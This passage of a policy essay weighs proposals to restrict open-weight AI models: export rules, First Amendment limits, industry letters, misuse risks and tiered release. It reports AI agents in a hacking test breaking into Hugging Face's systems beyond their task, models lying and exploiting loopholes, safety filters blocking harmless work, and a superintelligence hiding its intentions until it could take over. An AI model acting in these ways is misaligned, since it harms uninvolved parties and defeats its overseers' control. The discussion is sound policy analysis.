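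Congress could end the exemption for published weights, as the Future of Life Institute has suggested. Another article in Just Security objects that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, which would destroy open access. Supporters of a release ban want that outcome. The article also argues that such controls would do little to reduce foreign risks or misuse at home. This objection is stronger, because a person in the United States can misuse a model without exporting it, and foreigners can use models from other countries.

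### The First Amendment

An American release ban would also have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how courts might rule. Aaron Scher is also the lead author of MIRI's November draft, and the paper favours restricting dangerous models, but it takes the legal objections seriously.

Mark and Scher think that weights probably do not count as speech. They rely on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an academic who wanted to publish an encryption program. The courts protected his source code, which programmers read and discuss, but by Mark and Scher's account the appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, which only machines read. They argue that weights are more like object code because nobody communicates ideas by discussing trillions of parameters one by one. The programs used to train a model, however,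 would probably be protected.

This argument might fail in court. Nobody can read the numbers in a music file either, but a law against publishing songs would clearly restrict speech. Mark and Scher themselves expect courts to protect text that people produce with language models, and a judge might decide that banning the weights restricts that speech. *Bernstein* does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech.

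If weights are speech, an outright ban on publishing them could be a prior restraint, a government prohibition on speech before it happens. Courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government could hardly show this for every model above a compute threshold.

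A rule that requires approval for each model has a better chance. According to Mark and Scher, courts accept licensing of speech if the law includes four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing an application
- a prompt decision
- the right to challenge the decision in court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The outcome would also depend on what the regulator tests. If it tests for behaviour, such as whether a model seeks power, a court might consider the rule neutral about the content of speech. The government would then only have to show that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. Courts have upheld several restrictions on software because of what the software does, including limits on code that helps people make untraceable "ghost guns".

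If the regulator tests for particular text, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, a court might apply strict scrutiny, which requires a rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws meet that standard. But in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think that a model's help with biological weapons would fit this precedent, but that some courts might find loss of control too abstract. This is a problem for plans meant mainly to prevent loss of control.

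The plans would need some redrafting to include the four safeguards. ControlAI and Aguirre require the developer to prove that a model is safe, whereas a court might require the government to prove that it isn't. MIRI's November draft lacks clear standards because it lets inspectors refuse a training run but doesn't list the permitted grounds.

The First Amendment may be less of an obstacle for MIRI's proposal, because its main rules limit the use of chips, and Mark and Scher consider hardware to be outside the amendment. Limiting how many operations a data centre performs has little to do with speech. A training cap therefore seems safer in court than a release ban, but MIRI's restrictions on publishing research would face the same difficulties as a ban on publishing weights, or worse.

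Mark and Scher also conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could approve or refuse models, because courts expect such important powers to be clearly authorised. They worry that even with a law, an agency's normal rulemaking might be too slow to keep up with AI.

### What the two governments want

The American government has mostly encouraged open models. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, lets developers choose between open and closed release and promises a supportive environment for open models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" are promoting more open AI, and that Washington sees strategic value in it.

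China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, also from July 2025, supports cross-border open-source communities. The House report describes the spread of Chinese models as a strategy to make other countries dependent on them. That is an accusation by politicians in a rival country, but whatever China's motives, it would give up a commercial advantage if it banned open release.

Much of the worry in Washington is about who makes the models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions on Chinese developers are possible, and the debate has included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. In November 2026, officials were considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose any use of Chinese AI on their websites. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the government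 had not restricted or punished the Chinese developers.

Many of the proposed responses would produce more open models. The House report recommends that the United States build up its own open-weight industry. The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting leading American developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, if they agree to publish capable open models on a regular schedule. But each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

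Industry would resist anything stricter. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. An article in Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models is a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. That position is closer to the AI Act than to any of the three main plans.

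The American midterm elections of November 2026 may make some regulation more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House support tighter export controls on chips, and that one business group wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. But export controls limit what China can train, whereas a training cap would also limit American companies. None of the bills pending in early December came close to imposing such a cap.

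No government has adopted MIRI's drafts, ControlAI's plan or Aguirre's. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but MIRI's proposed treaty would also require mutual inspections and binding limits.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed a Future of Life Institute statement in October 2025 that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely, and strong public support. The statement does not mention compute limits or open weights, so people can sign it and still disagree with all three plans about which models a company may publish.

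## Do the reasons for closing the general tier hold?

Somebody who wants to prevent superintelligence does not have to oppose open release. The argument for closing the general tier combines a forecast, that people could not control a superintelligence, with four claims about general-purpose models:

1. Nobody can recall a model after its weights are public.
2. A model's safeguards do not survive modification.
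3. Anyone can turn an open general-purpose model into an agent, which works towards a goal over many steps by itself.
4. Nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

No single plan contains the whole argument in this form. The forecast and the point about prediction come from Scher and colleagues, and much of the rest comes from Aguirre and the Gladstone report.

### The evidence for the four claims

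Both sides accept that release is irreversible. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions, concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

The claim about safeguards is well supported for refusal training, and researchers are working on sturdier safeguards. Özcan and colleagues describe three methods that they consider early-stage. One adds defensive layers to a model, another encrypts its parameters so that only people with a key can modify it, and a third, "unlearning", tries to erase dangerous knowledge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, says that open frontier models are unsafe and nothing can fix this. This overstates the evidence, since some method may eventually work, but a regulator deciding about a strong model today could not count on one.

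Turning a model into an agent is easy. It takes a program that gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the results, and many such programs are free. Lwin (2026), in *AI Openness Report*, looked at 891 projects with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 40% of the agent projects had had no stars a year earlier. But customers can also build agents on closed models through an API, although nobody can monitor or cut off an agent built on a private copy of a model. A weak model also limits what an agent built on it can do.

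The claim about prediction is true of particular abilities. Scores on broad indexes rise fairly steadily, but nobody knows which score makes a model dangerous. Experts can err in either direction. Mowshowitz, for example, admits that open models become dangerous at a higher level of capability than he expected.

This uncertainty supports a training cap better than a release ban, because a developer can test a finished model before deciding whether to publish it. But the tests can miss capabilities that other people will later bring out with better post-training methods.

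An open model from 2019 was also impossible to recall, and anyone could remove any safeguards it had, yet nobody was in danger. These facts mean that a developer has only one chance to get the release decision right, but the danger of a wrong decision depends on the model's abilities.

### The forecast about superintelligence

The case for closing the whole general tier, including models that seem harmless, depends heavily on the forecast. The forecast has the least direct evidence of any part of the case, because nobody has built a superintelligence.

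Scher and colleagues say they will not fully defend their view that AI companies are failing to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, but they give some reasons for it. Training sets billions of weights that nobody can read, so nobody can give a model a goal by editing them. Current models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, although their developers try to prevent both. In a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

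Neither the failures nor the survey shows that people could not control a superintelligence. The failures are real, but they occurred in much weaker systems, and the survey measures what researchers expect.

An incident in July 2026 is more direct evidence. While OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with the test. Mowshowitz quotes Paul Novosad, who usually makes fun of the pessimists' predictions, as saying that this went almost exactly as they had predicted: an agent with a task took a very expansive view of the resources it could use. The incident shows that a developer can lose control of a closed system. It also shows the value of keeping the weights private. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that the model has been permanently deactivated, which OpenAI could not have done to an open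 model once others had downloaded it.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments do not need certainty, because a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt. If the estimate is even roughly right, it is a strong reason to stop development. It is a much weaker reason to ban only open release, because closed companies could still build the system that the forecast is about. A release ban might slow the race a little, since fewer groups would have a strong model to start from. The case for a release ban without a cap therefore rests mostly on misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

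### The open letter of July 2026

Misuse was also the main safety issue in a public dispute that began after Moonshot released Kimi K3. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition.

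Microsoft's letter followed two days later. Its first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, and Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the first weekend. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The signatories argue that open models give more people access to AI, increase competition, and let customers control their own data. On safety, they say that closed models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which means that somebody has to suffer the harm first. That is reasonable for a product that a company can withdraw, but an open model stays available afterwards.

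The letter does not mention superintelligence, so it does not answer the main argument for the three plans. It was aimed at Washington, where officials were considering whether to ban American companies from using Chinese models. Mowshowitz quotes the policy writer Anton Leicht, who calls the letter pushback against "an agenda that mostly doesn't exist". One exception is the Gladstone report, which recommended that the government consider a release ban.

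In a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he points out that it could do so in secret, without publishing anything. He also worries about misuse and thinks open models may carry a higher risk than closed ones, but a ban on their use by American businesses would not stop criminals.

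Amodei asks the United States to take three other measures: keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The testing rule could prevent some open releases, because an open model might fail where an equally capable closed model, behind filters and monitoring, would pass. Anthropic's position is still consistent with its denial, since it opposes banning open models as a category. But it supports a release condition that the strongest open models might fail, which is why Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, finds the statement ambiguous. He says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

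Each side accuses the other of acting from self-interest, and both are partly right. A ban on Chinese models would protect Anthropic from cheap competitors, as Amodei acknowledges. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when models are cheap and plentiful. OpenAI signed the letter within days of the report that it was warning policymakers about powerful open models, which suggests that signing it committed a company to very little.

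### Power in fewer hands

Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which signed the letter. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he agrees that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons, but he objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier and which research is allowed. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski thinks its deeper mistake was to assume it had the right to make that decision.

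Anthropic's safety filters kept interrupting Ben Pouladian, an investor who owns Nvidia shares, while he was writing a primer on biotechnology. He wants AI companies to publish the thresholds at which their filters act and how often those filters stop harmless work.

Scher and colleagues reply that racing would concentrate power far more. If a company built a superintelligence and managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would command an unrivalled technology, and little could stop them from keeping that power permanently. A halt would give countries time to prepare. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and suggest protecting against this with narrow legal authority, transparency and shared control between countries.

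This is a good reply if superintelligence is close and the halt applies to everyone. It does not justify a release ban without a training cap, which would leave the leading companies racing while taking strong models away from everyone else. Even MIRI's treaty would give those companies a lasting advantage, because they could keep selling the closed models they had already trained while the cap stopped newcomers from training anything comparable.

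Mowshowitz adds that openness could itself reduce people's freedom because, as he argued in 2024, governments would end up policing home computers if sufficiently dangerous models spread.

Konwinski proposes a research commons in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power and state-of-the-art models. He does not demand openness whatever the consequences, and a commons could spread control over AI without publishing every model. The public AI projects that Aguirre favours would do something similar. But a commons that trained frontier models would break MIRI's cap, just as a company would.

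### Research and outside scrutiny

Microsoft's letter compares open models to open-source software, which many people inspect and improve. Mowshowitz replies that open weights mostly lack this benefit. When a programmer finds a flaw in open-source software, other people can read the faulty lines, check the repair and install it. Weights contain no lines that people can read and check in this way. If a researcher discovers that a model gives out instructions for a weapon, the developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants the instructions will keep the old one.

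Open weights are still very useful to researchers, who can modify and study them more freely than closed models. Work on safeguards depends on this freedom, and some of the evidence that people can strip a model's protections comes from experiments on open models such as gpt-oss. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

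A developer can also give researchers full access to the weights without putting them online. Mowshowitz considers this a better trade-off for dangerous models, but warns against repeating what Meta did with the first version of Llama, whose weights leaked after Meta gave download links to a large group. Researchers could instead work on computers that the developer or a public body controls, though a developer that controls access can keep its critics out.

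The needs of researchers are a strong reason not to close the entire general tier, since many experiments require only models of modest ability. They are a weaker reason to publish the most capable models. Models that are already public would remain available under any of the plans, but they would become less representative of the frontier if closed development continued.

### Defenders and attackers

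The letter's main security argument is that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave an example at a conference in July. He said it was his understanding that Hugging Face had used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems because it could not get a closed model to help.

Pouladian, who reports the remark, warns that it is second-hand. Hugging Face's staff may have chosen an open model because it was faster, or because they could not let the data leave their own systems. But he finds the remark's explanation plausible, because an investigator has to paste real attack code into the model, and a filter can misclassify this as a request to write an attack. He also concedes that an open model can't distinguish a defender from an attacker either.

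Amodei doubts that wide access always favours defenders, and he is most worried about biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID vaccines. Scher and colleagues add that attackers may succeed first even where defenders would eventually win.

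Pouladian suspects that a model helps an attacker less than Amodei thinks, because the hard part of making a biological weapon is practical skill and knowledge of failures that nobody writes up. He calls this the weakest part of his case and says a study showing a large benefit to attackers would change his mind.

The argument for defenders is fairly good for software, where a company can sometimes repair a flaw within days. Nobody has shown that it holds for biology, where the worst outcomes are much more severe. Amodei wants to settle the matter by testing models before release, but testing can only show what a model adds to an attacker's abilities, not how quickly a country could produce and distribute a vaccine.

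### Months of warning

In August 2026, Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that AI safety groups should not spend their political capital on a ban on open models, although he doubts that they will be sustainable in the long run. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If companies learn to control closed models, they will have about six months to warn everyone and prepare before open models become equally capable.

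Alexander also expects misuse to start small. He predicts that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective. An anthrax campaign will then kill two people instead of one, and the government will panic and ban everything. He does not apply this reasoning to a takeover by superintelligence, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, so governments would have to prevent the takeover in advance.

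He acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack during the period when the results would still be small. A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the speed of progress. Going from 2 times to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings. Suppose effectiveness doubles every six months, and serious attempts occur at random, once every two years on average. The nine doublings take 4.5 years, and the chance of no attempt in that time is:

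e^(−4.5 ÷ 2) ≈ 11%

If effectiveness doubles every two months, the period shrinks to 18 months and the chance of no attempt rises to 47%. These inputs are invented. Alexander thinks attempts would become more frequent as AI made them more effective, which would lower both results. Alexander also thinks hacking alone will probably alarm governments in time.

The warning might also be shorter than the six months he assumes. That figure fits Epoch AI's estimate for cyber ability, but its estimate for general ability was four months. Attackers also need time to prepare. If the first serious attack used a model that had been public for eight months, stronger open models would probably have been released by the time the government reacted, and they could not be recalled.

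Mowshowitz agrees that smaller disasters would probably come before a complete loss of control, but he expects governments to do little until people get seriously hurt. After the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down. He reads the bill as not covering open models. The bill is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a disaster caused by an open model, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's.

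Alexander's argument works best for hacking, because attacks are common enough to provide early warnings and the damage is usually repairable. Relying on it for biology means gambling that the first attacks will be small. The argument gives no reason to delay a training cap aimed at superintelligence, because Alexander says superintelligence might not give any warning.

### Tiered openness

Özcan and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank, propose basing how openly a model is released on its demonstrated safety. Most models could stay fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a risk threshold but was useful to science, vetted researchers could download it, much as they can apply for sensitive medical data from the UK Biobank. Other users could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for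 any of these arrangements.

Without common standards, each company decides for itself. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure knowledge of weapons, so they do not prove that R1 was equally dangerous, but nobody had required a comparable test.

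Setting the thresholds would be difficult. Özcan and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes develop them with experts in fields such as biology, but experts can agree on the facts and still disagree about the urgency. The National Academies of Sciences and the RAND Corporation both concluded that AI at the time could not fully automate the creation of a biological threat. The National Academies, which studied specialised design tools, were fairly reassuring, but RAND, which studied language models, warned that these were rapidly approaching expert level in biology.

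Vetted downloads could leak, as the first Llama did, so a sandbox would be safer for the most dangerous models. Like a release ban, tiers would do little unless China took part. Anthropic has the same problem with mandatory testing. Amodei thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because cooperation would be in China's interest too.

The Centre for Future Generations, where Özcan and colleagues work, has since combined tiers with a plan to prepare society for misuse. It would also direct European public procurement, worth about €2 trillion a year, towards European developers of open models. The Manhattan Institute, which wants leading American companies to publish models on a schedule, admits that the range of suitable models may be narrow, because they have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual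 property.

Tiers are a better response to misuse than closing the whole general tier, because they restrict only the models that tests show to be dangerous. Those tests may miss abilities that people discover later, so a cautious regulator would leave a wide margin. But tiers don't stop a company from training a superintelligence and keeping it private. Someone who accepts the forecast would still want a training cap, and could use tiers to decide which models below the cap a developer may publish. MIRI's cap would leave few dangerous models to sort, while Aguirre's could leave many.
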